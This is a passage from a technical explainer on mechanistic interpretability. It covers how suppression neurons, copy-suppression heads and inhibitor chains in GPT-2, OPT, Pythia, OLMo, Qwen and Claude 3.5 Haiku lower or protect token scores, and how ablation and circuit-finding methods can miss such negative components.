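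### Reading an ablation

A small change after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. The component may have a large direct effect that suppressors were already cancelling, or that other heads replaced after the ablation. Measuring the direct effect alone isn't enough either. Early attention layers in Chinchilla had almost no direct effect, but when McGrath and colleagues removed them, the total effects were large because later layers depended on their output.

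The right figure to report depends on the question. In the example with one suppressor, 4 measures how much the copier writes towards "Mary", and 2 measures how much the model would lose without it. Reporting both, along with which later components changed, shows where the difference comes from.

Path patching can recover the larger figure by holding later components at their original outputs. Rushing and Nanda recommend it, along with avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalization fixed. Holding a suppressor's output fixed isolates the copier's direct effect, but the suppressor then keeps subtracting a prediction that no longer exists. The model would be unlikely to reach that state on ordinary text.

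The same problem affects model compression. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia 410M at low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so checking only the output would have missed about two-thirds of the damage.

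## Neurons that lower the scores of words

MLP neurons can also lower the scores of words, and they accounted for part of the self-repair in Chinchilla and Llama. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so researchers can tell which words it targets from its weights, without running the model.

### Finding a neuron's targets

A neuron in GPT-2 has an input vector, w_in, and an output vector, w_out. It takes the dot product of w_in with the normalized residual stream, adds a constant, and passes the result through a function called GELU to get its activation, a. It then adds a × w_out to the stream. If one ignores the final layer normalization, its direct effect on the logit of token t is

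change in logit(t) = a × (u(t) · w_out)

where u(t) is the token's unembedding vector. Multiplying the whole unembedding matrix by w_out gives this dot product for every token in the vocabulary, and the most negative entries are the words the neuron lowers most.

The result also depends on the sign of the activation a. Suppose the dot product is −0.5 for "love" and 0.1 for "war". With an activation of 2, the neuron lowers the score of "love" by 1 and raises that of "war" by 0.2. With an activation of −2, it does the reverse. Negative activations have little effect in GPT-2, because GELU never goes below about −0.17, and they don't occur in models that use ReLU. In most current models, they matter a great deal because neurons can have large activations of either sign.

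### Erasing the word just read

Some neurons lower the score of the word that the model has just read. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found them in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They first looked for token detectors, neurons that respond to a particular word whatever comes before it. A neuron counted if it responded to at most five tokens, activated at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and rarely activated otherwise. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most responded to variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

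When the researchers projected the detectors' output vectors onto the vocabulary, the highest-scoring words were plausible continuations. A detector for "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", and one for "school" raised the score of "district". The lowest-scoring words were often the ones that had triggered the neuron. The "weather" detector, for example, lowered the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors lowered the scores of their own triggers.

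Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing information that the model no longer needs. The stream at each position starts out representing the current word and must end up representing the next one. These neurons subtract the current word, whereas researchers had generally assumed that later additions simply outweigh it. The subtraction may also help more directly, by countering a tendency to repeat words. In a model with a shared embedding matrix, like GPT-2, the starting vector for "weather" also raises the score of "weather" as the next word.

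This differs from copy suppression because a token detector activates on the word at the current position whether or not the model is about to predict it. The detectors are also in the first half of the network, so the projection shows the direction a neuron pushes but not how far the word's final logit moves after later layers respond.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

Neurons near the output have a more direct effect on the logits. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared neurons' activations on 100 million tokens to find neurons that behaved alike in every copy. In one copy, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met their threshold. In the later layers, almost all of these neurons belonged to one of three types:

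- A prediction neuron raises a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. One raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.
- A suppression neuron lowers such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another lowers years.
- A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

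The kurtosis and skew of the logit effects separate the types automatically. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the difference from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few tokens have extreme values. Skew is the average cube of that difference, so it is positive when the extreme values are high and negative when they are low. The following idealised neurons act on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

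| Effect of the neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 500 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Lowers 500 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Raises half the tokens by 1 and lowers the rest by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gurnee and colleagues applied these statistics to every neuron in the five models, not just the ones that recurred. Prediction neurons became common after about the middle layer and more common towards the output. In the last few layers, suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, so it does not depend on GPT-2's shared embedding matrix.

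*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the count to Microsoft's Phi models. Prediction neurons were most numerous about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model. The Phi models had the most of both, with nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer classified as prediction neurons and 25% as suppression neurons, at least three times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

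Lad and colleagues call the final stage "residual sharpening" because they think suppression neurons clear away features and candidate words that the model no longer needs. Lowering the scores of unlikely words does sharpen a prediction, but lowering the score of the leading word flattens it. To see which happened, they used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the prediction after each layer. Entropy is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it. In some models, including some of the Pythia family, entropy rose in the last layers. Suppression neurons may have contributed by making the model less confident in its leading word, but those layers also contain attention heads and other neurons, and total entropy doesn't show which components caused the rise.

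### Firing before the words they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one that they suppress. For a neuron that lowers the scores of years, that could be a token such as "1970". If the neuron existed to rule years out, one would expect it to activate mostly where no year is coming.

Their explanation is that the neurons activate when a word from the set is plausible but not certain. Suppose a year is plausible at 2% of positions and follows at 40% of those, but follows at only 0.1% of the rest. A neuron that activates at exactly the plausible positions will activate before about 89% of all years, and at only 1.2% of the positions where no year follows. A year is therefore much more likely when the neuron activates, even though none follows 60% of the time. If the prediction neurons have already given years a probability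 of 70% at these positions, lowering it toward 40% reduces the average loss.

Suppression neurons resemble copy suppression heads in that they act where the model already favours the word they suppress. But head 10.7 needs an earlier copy of the word in the text, while a suppression neuron for years can act on a year that hasn't appeared before.

The models have several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same set of words. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for an ensemble, in which each neuron gives a noisy estimate of whether a year comes next and the sum is more accurate than any single estimate. If 16 estimates have independent errors of the same size, their average has an error only a quarter as large. But averaging doesn't explain why some of the neurons lower the scores, since 16 prediction neurons would reduce the noise just as well. If the prediction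 neurons tended to make the same mistake, such as overrating years after every "in", suppression neurons that responded to that mistake could subtract it, but nobody has yet shown that they do this.

Lad and colleagues tested part of the ensemble idea on words ending in "-ing". They collected passages of 24 tokens, half of them followed by a token ending in "-ing", and took the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the neurons' activations whether the next token ended in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than any probe based on one, and some combinations of prediction neurons did better than the model's own top guess.

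The single neurons that best predicted the "-ing" ending were suppression neurons, some of which did about as well as the model. This fits the finding about years, because a suppressor's activation carries information about the next word even when its output lowers that word's score. The support for the ensemble idea is weaker, because a probe learns its own weight for each neuron and can use a suppressor's activation as evidence for "-ing", whereas the model adds the suppressor's output with a negative effect. The experiment shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but not that the model combines it as the probe does.

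### Flattening every score at once

A neuron can also make the model less confident without lowering the score of any particular word. Gurnee and colleagues found one by looking for neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalised large weights, so any that remained were presumably useful. Neuron 945 in the last layer had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model. However, its output vector changed the logits more evenly than any other neuron's, so it seemed to have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

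Gurnee and colleagues use the term "entropy neuron" for a neuron that acts through the final layer normalization. It writes a large vector nearly orthogonal to the unembedding vectors. This adds little to any logit directly, but it increases the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization divides the stream by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

In the earlier example, the logits were 5 for "Mary", 3 for "John" and 2 for "the". If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, they become 2.5, 1.5 and 1.

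| | Mary | John | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Probability after the divisor doubles | 63% | 23% | 14% |

The ranking of the words stays the same, but "Mary" leads by less. A suppression neuron that lowered the score of "Mary" enough could put "John" first, which an entropy neuron cannot do by changing the divisor alone.

To test this account, the researchers held the neuron's activation at a series of fixed values and compared the effects with those of 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. Larger values greatly increased the divisor and the entropy of the prediction but mostly left the rank of the correct word unchanged. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident. Neuron 2882, in the previous layer, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and reduced the entropy. GPT-2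 Small has a similar pair with stronger effects.

Fixing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron can do, but not when the model uses it. The researchers also found cases where higher activation reduced entropy, so the account is incomplete. Direct logit attribution attributes almost no effect to an entropy neuron. Researchers sometimes hold the normalization fixed during ablation to avoid a misleading kind of self-repair, but this removes the route through which the neuron acts.

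### Neurons that can add or subtract

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors in place of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the normalized stream. Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the gate mostly determines whether the neuron acts. The second factor can have either sign, and it determines whether the neuron adds its output vector or subtracts it. The table shows the result for a neuron whose output vector points towards "review".

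| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Effect on "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Raises it |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Lowers it |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 | Lowers it slightly |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Raises it slightly |
| −8 | 2 or −2 | About 0 | Almost none |

The same neuron can therefore be a prediction neuron in one sentence and a suppression neuron in another. In OLMo-7B, an open model, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in layer 30 that raises the score of "when" if its activation is negative and lowers it if its activation is positive. The activation is negative if the residual stream favours other time-related words but not yet "when".

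This also undermines the use of skew to label gated neurons. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change a neuron's behaviour, since the two changes cancel, but it reverses the sign of every logit effect computed from w_out, and therefore the sign of the skew. A gated neuron that looked like a suppression neuron would then look like a prediction neuron. Kurtosis still shows that a gated neuron acts on a narrow set of words, but whether it raises or lowers their scores also depends on the sign of its activation.

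Gerstner and Schütze instead used the cosine similarities between each neuron's three vectors to compare what it reads with what it writes. An enrichment neuron writes in roughly the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron writes against it. If the residual stream favours "review", a depletion neuron that detects this subtracts some of "review" from the stream. These labels describe how a neuron's output relates to its input, so a depletion neuron need not act on a recognisable set of words, and a suppression neuron need not detect the words whose scores it lowers.

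They applied this to 12 models with gated neurons. In every model, the typical neuron wrote partly along its input direction in the early-middle layers and slightly against it in the last layers. Clear depletion neurons, with a cosine below −0.5, were uncommon but concentrated near the output. They suggest that these neurons do the clearing-up that Lad and colleagues attribute to the final stage, though they had not yet tested this by ablation.

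Older models seem arranged differently. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with nearly opposite input and output vectors were mostly in the first quarter of the network, and OPT's token detectors are also in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models have a different internal structure. The gate could explain the difference, but the newer models also differ in size and training data.

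Even a clear depletion neuron can be hard to summarise. One in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that points away from "again". Its strong positive activations lower the score of "again", often after punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". But after "once", where "again" is a natural continuation, the gate is slightly below zero and the activation is weakly negative, which raises the score slightly. Researchers often treat Swish as if it were ReLU, which would miss this second effect.

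### Reading each sign separately

A single description of a neuron will look muddled if the neuron does one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so only when its activation is negative, which subtracts its output vector. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The two questions are about unrelated subjects, but the neuron's output has the same effect in both. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

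*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called "neuron poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as a single job. It is also unclear from these figures alone how much of the improvement comes from separating the signs, since better tools and newer models contribute too.

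Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters have most of their influence through the top 3% and the bottom 3% of their activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model uses a mixture of experts, which runs only some of its neurons on each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that those without a mixture of experts need to keep a larger share of their neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. Although the share falls with size, the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

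A 2.9% rise in loss matters for the study of suppression, because removing the direct effect of head 10.7 from GPT-2 Small raised the loss by only about 0.3%. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but a test that allows a 2.9% rise could miss the removal of several suppressors of that importance.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully account for its choice between singular and plural verbs on a standard test. This circuit is as compact as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They marked each of the main neurons with a plus or a minus, apparently for the sign of its activation, so a minus doesn't mark a suppressor. For example, one neuron with a minus,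 in layer 23, helps the model name a capital. Changing the strength of this neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead in most of 50 similar questions.

Suppressors would be hard to find in that circuit for another reason. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to the sum of the five highest logits, and kept only those with a positive score above a threshold. A neuron that mainly lowered "Austin" would have had a negative score, so the method would have excluded it.

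## Chains in which one inhibitor blocks another

A component can make a word more likely without directly raising its score, by weakening something that would have lowered that score or put another word first. Researchers have documented three chains that seem to work this way, two in GPT-2 Small and one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | S-inhibition and name mover heads | Heads 10.7 and 11.10 | Known names in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
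|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The name movers copy "Mary" | "Mary" keeps part of its score | The model answers "Basketball" |
| Threat | The name movers attend to "John" | Head 11.10 lowers "Mary" | "Can't answer" features start an apology |
| What removes the threat | The S-inhibition heads | Head 10.7, by lowering "Mary" first | Features for known people and known answers |
| Intervention | Change what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers' queries | Cut 10.7's influence on later components, with and without the route to 11.10 | Turn the known-answer features up or down |

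### Turning attention away from "John"

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so attention to "John" reduces their support for "Mary". When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs only in the input to the name movers' queries, attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John" and the logit difference fell. They let the heads after the name movers respond as usual, and the negative heads suppress "Mary" less when the name movers copy it less. The name movers' support for "Mary" therefore probably fell by more than the drop in the logit difference shows.

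It is harder to say whether the S-inhibition heads reduce attention to "John" or direct it to "Mary", because attention weights must sum to one. If a name mover starts with equal attention scores for "Mary", "John" and one other token, either lowering the score for "John" or raising the score for "Mary" increases the weight on "Mary".

| Change to the attention scores | Mary | John | Other token |
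|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Lower John's score by 2 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Raise Mary's score by 2 | 79% | 11% | 11% |

Lowering the score for "John" leaves "Mary" with the same score as the other token, while raising the score for "Mary" leaves "John" with the same score as that token. If the head could attend only to the two names, both changes would give "Mary" 88% and "John" 12%, and we couldn't distinguish them from the attention weights alone. The shift from "Mary" to "John" that Wang and colleagues report fits either description. The scores before softmax, or the attention given to other tokens, would be more informative.

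The answer may also depend on the sentence. The sparse autoencoder features described earlier suggest that the S-inhibition heads hold attention back from "John" in "Mary and John … John" but direct it to "Mary" in "John and Mary … John". Only the first case looks like double prevention.

Even there, the comparison with Billy and Suzy is imperfect, because "Mary" receives the attention that "John" loses, whereas Billy's shot adds nothing to Suzy's plane. Suppose a name mover attends only to the two names and adds 4 logits in total, divided in proportion to its attention. Lowering John's attention score by 2 cuts John's share from 2 logits to about 0.5 and raises Mary's from 2 to about 3.5. Half of the increase in the logit difference therefore comes from extra support for "Mary". The S-inhibition heads also act on the name movers directly, much as a trigger acts on the gun in Skow's example.

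The model makes many more errors on sentences that repeat both names, possibly because the inhibition is misdirected. Wang and colleagues noticed that in these sentences the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". If the heads turn the name movers away from both names, "John" is no longer at a disadvantage. However, Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the model processes these sentences.

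### Two suppressors in a row

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 both suppress words that the model already predicts. When 10.7 suppresses a word, it weakens the prediction that 11.10 responds to, so 11.10 suppresses the word less.

Suppose a copying head adds 4 to Mary's logit, and each of two later suppressors removes half of what reaches it.

| | Copier | Earlier suppressor | Later suppressor | Mary's logit |
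|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three working | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Earlier suppressor removed | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Later suppressor removed | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both suppressors removed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The earlier suppressor has a direct effect of −2 on Mary's logit but a total effect of only −1, because the logit is 1 with it and 2 without it. The two effects differ because the earlier suppressor also prevents 1 unit of suppression by the later suppressor.

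The same result follows from the copier's four routes to the logit:

- The direct route contributes 4.
- The route through the earlier suppressor alone contributes 4 × (−0.5) = −2.
- The route through the later suppressor alone also contributes 4 × (−0.5) = −2.
- The route through both contributes 4 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 1.

Signs multiply along a route because each link passes on a change either in the same direction or in reverse, and two reversals restore the original direction. A route with an even number of inhibiting links therefore raises the outcome, and one with an odd number lowers it. The total effect is the sum over all routes, so its sign can differ from that of a single route. In a real transformer, the factor by which each link scales a change also varies with the input, since attention and normalization aren't linear, so the rule is exact only for very small changes.

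Wang and colleagues removed the negative heads from their isolated circuit, and their results fit this pattern. Removing 11.10 raised the logit difference by only about 0.03 when 10.7 was in place, but by 0.80 when 10.7 had already been removed. Head 11.10 was evidently suppressing "Mary" much more once 10.7 was gone, and the increase was far greater than the doubling in the example. Head 10.7 can't compensate for 11.10 in the same way, because it comes a layer earlier.

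McDougall and colleagues tested the connection on ordinary web text. They kept 10.7's direct contribution to the logits but replaced its influence on every later component with an average. Head 11.10 then received a residual stream in which 10.7 had not lowered the predicted word, so it suppressed the word at full strength. Together, the two heads should suppress the word too much. In the example, Mary's logit would be 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 instead of 1, because the intervention removes the path that runs through both heads.

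This intervention raised the loss by 0.0016. Repeating it with the route from 10.7 to 11.10 left intact raised the loss by roughly half as much. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss therefore runs through 11.10, and the rest through other heads and MLPs.

However, the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions barely changed, which surprised McDougall and colleagues. Restoring a route that accounts for half of the harm might be expected to bring the predictions noticeably closer to normal. They give no explanation, but the definitions of the two measures narrow the possibilities. If the words in the text followed the intact model's probabilities exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL divergence. Any difference must therefore come from errors in those probabilities or from chance in the sample. Chance is possible because restoring the route reduced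 a loss of about 3.03 by only about 0.0008, and the loss at each position depends on the single word that followed. The experiment is reasonable evidence that 10.7 keeps 11.10 from suppressing too much, but weak evidence about how much of 10.7's overall influence on later components runs through 11.10.

The link between heads 10.7 and 11.10 also complicates other experiments. When McDougall and colleagues studied how the name movers affect later heads, they intervened on 10.7 together with the name movers. Otherwise, 11.10's response would have combined its reactions to the name movers and to 10.7.

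### Known names and the default apology

The chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku affects whether the model answers a question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model in a chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays. It output an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. For Michael Jordan, it output "Basketball".

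To compare the two cases, the researchers used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They built a replacement model of Haiku, in which 30 million features, which often have a recognisable meaning, replace the MLP neurons. They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its edges show how strongly each feature raises or lowers others.

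For Batkin, features related to sport pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed more strongly toward "I apologize". The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, and from "unknown name" features, which seem to activate for names in general. Not answering therefore appears to be the model's default.

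Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. The route from a known-answer feature to "Basketball" has two inhibiting links, so its overall effect is positive. The second link works by competition, because the "can't answer" features, when not inhibited, raise the score of the apology above that of "Basketball".

This kind of chain is easy to miss because the blocked inhibitor leaves little activity to trace. The "can't answer" features were weak or inactive on the Jordan prompt, so tracing back from "Basketball" would show little of them. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced back from the "can't answer" features to find what was inhibiting them.

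They then changed the features in the real model.

| Question | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | An apology | Turn up known-answer features | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Turn down known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
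| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Turn up unknown-name features | No refusal |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | An apology | Turn up known-answer features | A made-up answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper that Karpathy did not write | Turn down known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually a refusal |

The last two questions are about the AI researchers Karpathy and Batson. Batson is also an author of the paper. Haiku credited Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active on the Karpathy prompt, though less than for Jordan. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson.

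Lindsey and colleagues suggest that some hallucinations arise this way, because a familiar name can weaken the apology even when the model doesn't have the answer. Karpathy's name activates the features that respond to familiar names, but the model can't name a correct paper. Once it begins to answer, a well-known deep learning paper is a plausible guess.

The unknown-name features might have failed to cause a refusal for Jordan because the known-answer features were still suppressing the apology. But other interventions also had to be very strong, compared with the features' normal activations, to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that their circuit is only part of the mechanism. Very strong interventions can also change a model's output through routes it doesn't normally use.

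Kazei (2026) notes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that Ferrando and colleagues also found known-entity features that suppress refusals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Kazei's own results suggest that Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the opposite default. The model refused only 147 of 784 factual questions and answered 402 incorrectly. All the refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, so it seems to refuse in response to a cue about dates, not whenever it lacks an answer.

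Kazei found a feature in Qwen that produces the opening words of a refusal, but no concentrated feature for making up an answer. Qwen seemed to make up answers by attempting to answer as usual without the fact. If so, Qwen has no default refusal for known names to block, and direct inhibition of answering would be enough to explain its refusals, without double prevention.

Kazei's interventions also show that changing a response's first words may not change the decision to answer. Pushing Qwen's internal state toward refusal made most of the wrong answers open like refusals, but only about a third of these openings led to actual refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the internal state worked equally well. Pushing the internal state away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but did not change correct answers.

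### From single links to a whole chain

Even if each link in a chain works, the first component may not affect the outcome. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with another example from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Counterfactual dependence, meaning that one event would not have happened without another, is therefore not always transitive.

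The two-suppressor example produces the same pattern if the later suppressor instead always lowers Mary's logit to 1, regardless of its input.

| | Copier | Earlier suppressor | Later suppressor | Mary's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three working | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Earlier suppressor removed | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Later suppressor removed | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the earlier suppressor changes what the later one writes, and removing the later one changes Mary's logit. But removing the earlier one leaves Mary's logit at 1, because its effects along the two routes cancel.

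Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that guarantee transitivity. One set requires that the first component can put the middle one into any of its possible states, and that every route from the first component to the outcome passes through the middle one. Individual heads and neurons rarely meet these conditions, because many components influence each one and many routes bypass it. Head 10.7, for instance, writes to the logits directly as well as acting through head 11.10. The whole residual stream after a layer comes closer to meeting them, but it combines too much information to be a useful explanation.

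Some components that have little effect on the final answer explain how the important components arise, so it would be a mistake to discard them all. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that predicts the next item, but the circuit did not show what activated that feature. Mueller traced back from the feature instead of from the answer and found features that detect numbers, lists and increasing sequences. Lindsey and colleagues similarly started from the "can't answer" features.

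The S-inhibition chain has the strongest evidence, because Wang and colleagues changed one route and measured both the name movers' attention and the effect on the answer. They checked separately that the name movers copy what they attend to. It is still uncertain whether the change in attention is better described as prevention or redirection.

McDougall and colleagues also tested the link from 10.7 to 11.10 directly, by isolating that route and measuring the loss. They may have found that link because 11.10 responds to the word being less strongly predicted, which is a plausible inference from how copy suppression works. But 11.10 might also respond to other information in 10.7's output.

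More of the Haiku chain is inferred. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who released *circuit-tracer*, an open tool for drawing attribution graphs, explain that an edge measures one feature's direct effect on another while attention patterns and normalization are held fixed. This makes the calculation exact for the replacement model, but the graphs often miss features that matter because they change attention. Such a graph would therefore probably miss the key link in the S-inhibition chain.

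The interventions on Haiku only partly confirm the graph. Lindsey and colleagues hold features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. After that layer, effects that the graph predicts over several links may not exist in the real model. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's responses.

The Karpathy case is the best evidence for the whole chain. Turning down the known-answer and known-entity features increased the activations of the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and eventually the model refused. A stricter test would be to turn up the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt while holding the "can't answer" features at their normal values. If Haiku still named a sport, the known-answer features would be affecting the answer by some means other than suppressing the "can't answer" features.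 The examples are also favourably selected, since the researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Haiku may also contain chains like the one between 10.7 and 11.10. In late layers, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that activate just before a particular word and lower its score. One lowers "Austin" when the model is about to name the capital of Texas. Another lowers "rabbit" but raises the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence but are unsure of their exact role. If several respond to the same prediction, each one that acts should leave less for the next to suppress, as in GPT-2 Small.

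### When one cause stands in for another

Removing components one at a time can also miss a cause if another component would produce the same effect without it. In an example that Mueller takes from Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption.

Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption. While the name movers work, removing the backup heads changes little, so researchers are unlikely to find them without first removing the name movers. Mueller says simple ablation would still find the active cause, but this depends on how completely the backup replaces it. Removing all three name movers barely lowered the logit difference, so an ablation that measured only the output could have missed the name movers too.

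Something similar happens with the negative heads. Removing either one alone from the isolated circuit raised the logit difference by less than 0.2, but removing both raised it by 0.97.

The measured effect of a head also depends on which other heads are present. In the first two-suppressor example, removing the earlier suppressor raises Mary's logit by 1 if the later one is present and by 2 if it is absent. Both figures are correct, but only the first includes the earlier suppressor's protection of Mary's logit from the later one.

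Mueller argues that these puzzles, which assume an event either happens or doesn't, still apply to neural networks. Effects in a network are continuous, so even a weak cause should show up as a small change, but researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns the measurement into a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.2 logits, both negative heads would fail the test individually, although their combined effect is almost a full logit. Mueller concedes that when components have similar effects, those effects often just add up, and testing the components separately then works. Nobody had yet shown a language model in which several causes act at once and each is enough by itself, which is the other problem case.

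Testing every combination isn't practical, since even the 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit form about 67 million possible sets. Removing the components already found and searching again takes less computation, and Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way. Mueller also recommends turning inactive components on, in addition to turning active ones off. The Haiku experiments did both. The known-answer features weren't blocking the apology for Batkin on the original prompt, so only turning them up could show that they can.

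Wang and colleagues also used a greedy search, adding one head at a time, to find sets of heads whose removal affected the isolated circuit and the full model differently. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but the greedy search found sets with differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

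## How circuit-finding methods counted or missed negative components

The greedy search was one of several checks that Wang and colleagues ran on their circuit. They judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers kept these terms when they automated the search for circuits, but did not always measure the same things. Leaving out negative components can make a circuit look better, which complicates the measurements.

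### Three criteria for a circuit

F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, and C is the circuit, run with every head outside C replaced by its average output. C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads, K, also removed.

- A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56.
- It is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
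- It is minimal if every head v in it matters under some condition. For each head, there must be a set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The completeness criterion tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant components. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only the first route is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the model still answers correctly and the circuit no longer can.

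The minimality test measures a head's effect after removing a chosen set K of other heads, because some heads matter only when others are missing. Head 11.10, for example, matters only once 10.7 is removed. With a suitable K for each head, Wang and colleagues found that all 26 heads had an effect of at least 1%. The test uses the absolute value of the effect, so a head can pass by either raising or lowering the logit difference.

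### A simpler circuit with a smaller gap

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a "naive" circuit from the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It had half as many heads as the full circuit and no backup or negative heads. Its performance differed from the model's by 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it did better than the full circuit.

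Suppose, for example, that five components contribute +3, +2, +1, −1.5 and −1 to the logit difference, for a total of 3.5.

| Components in the circuit | Logit difference | Share of the model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.5 | 100% | 0 |
| +3 | 3 | 86% | 0.5 |
| +3, +2 | 5 | 143% | 1.5 |
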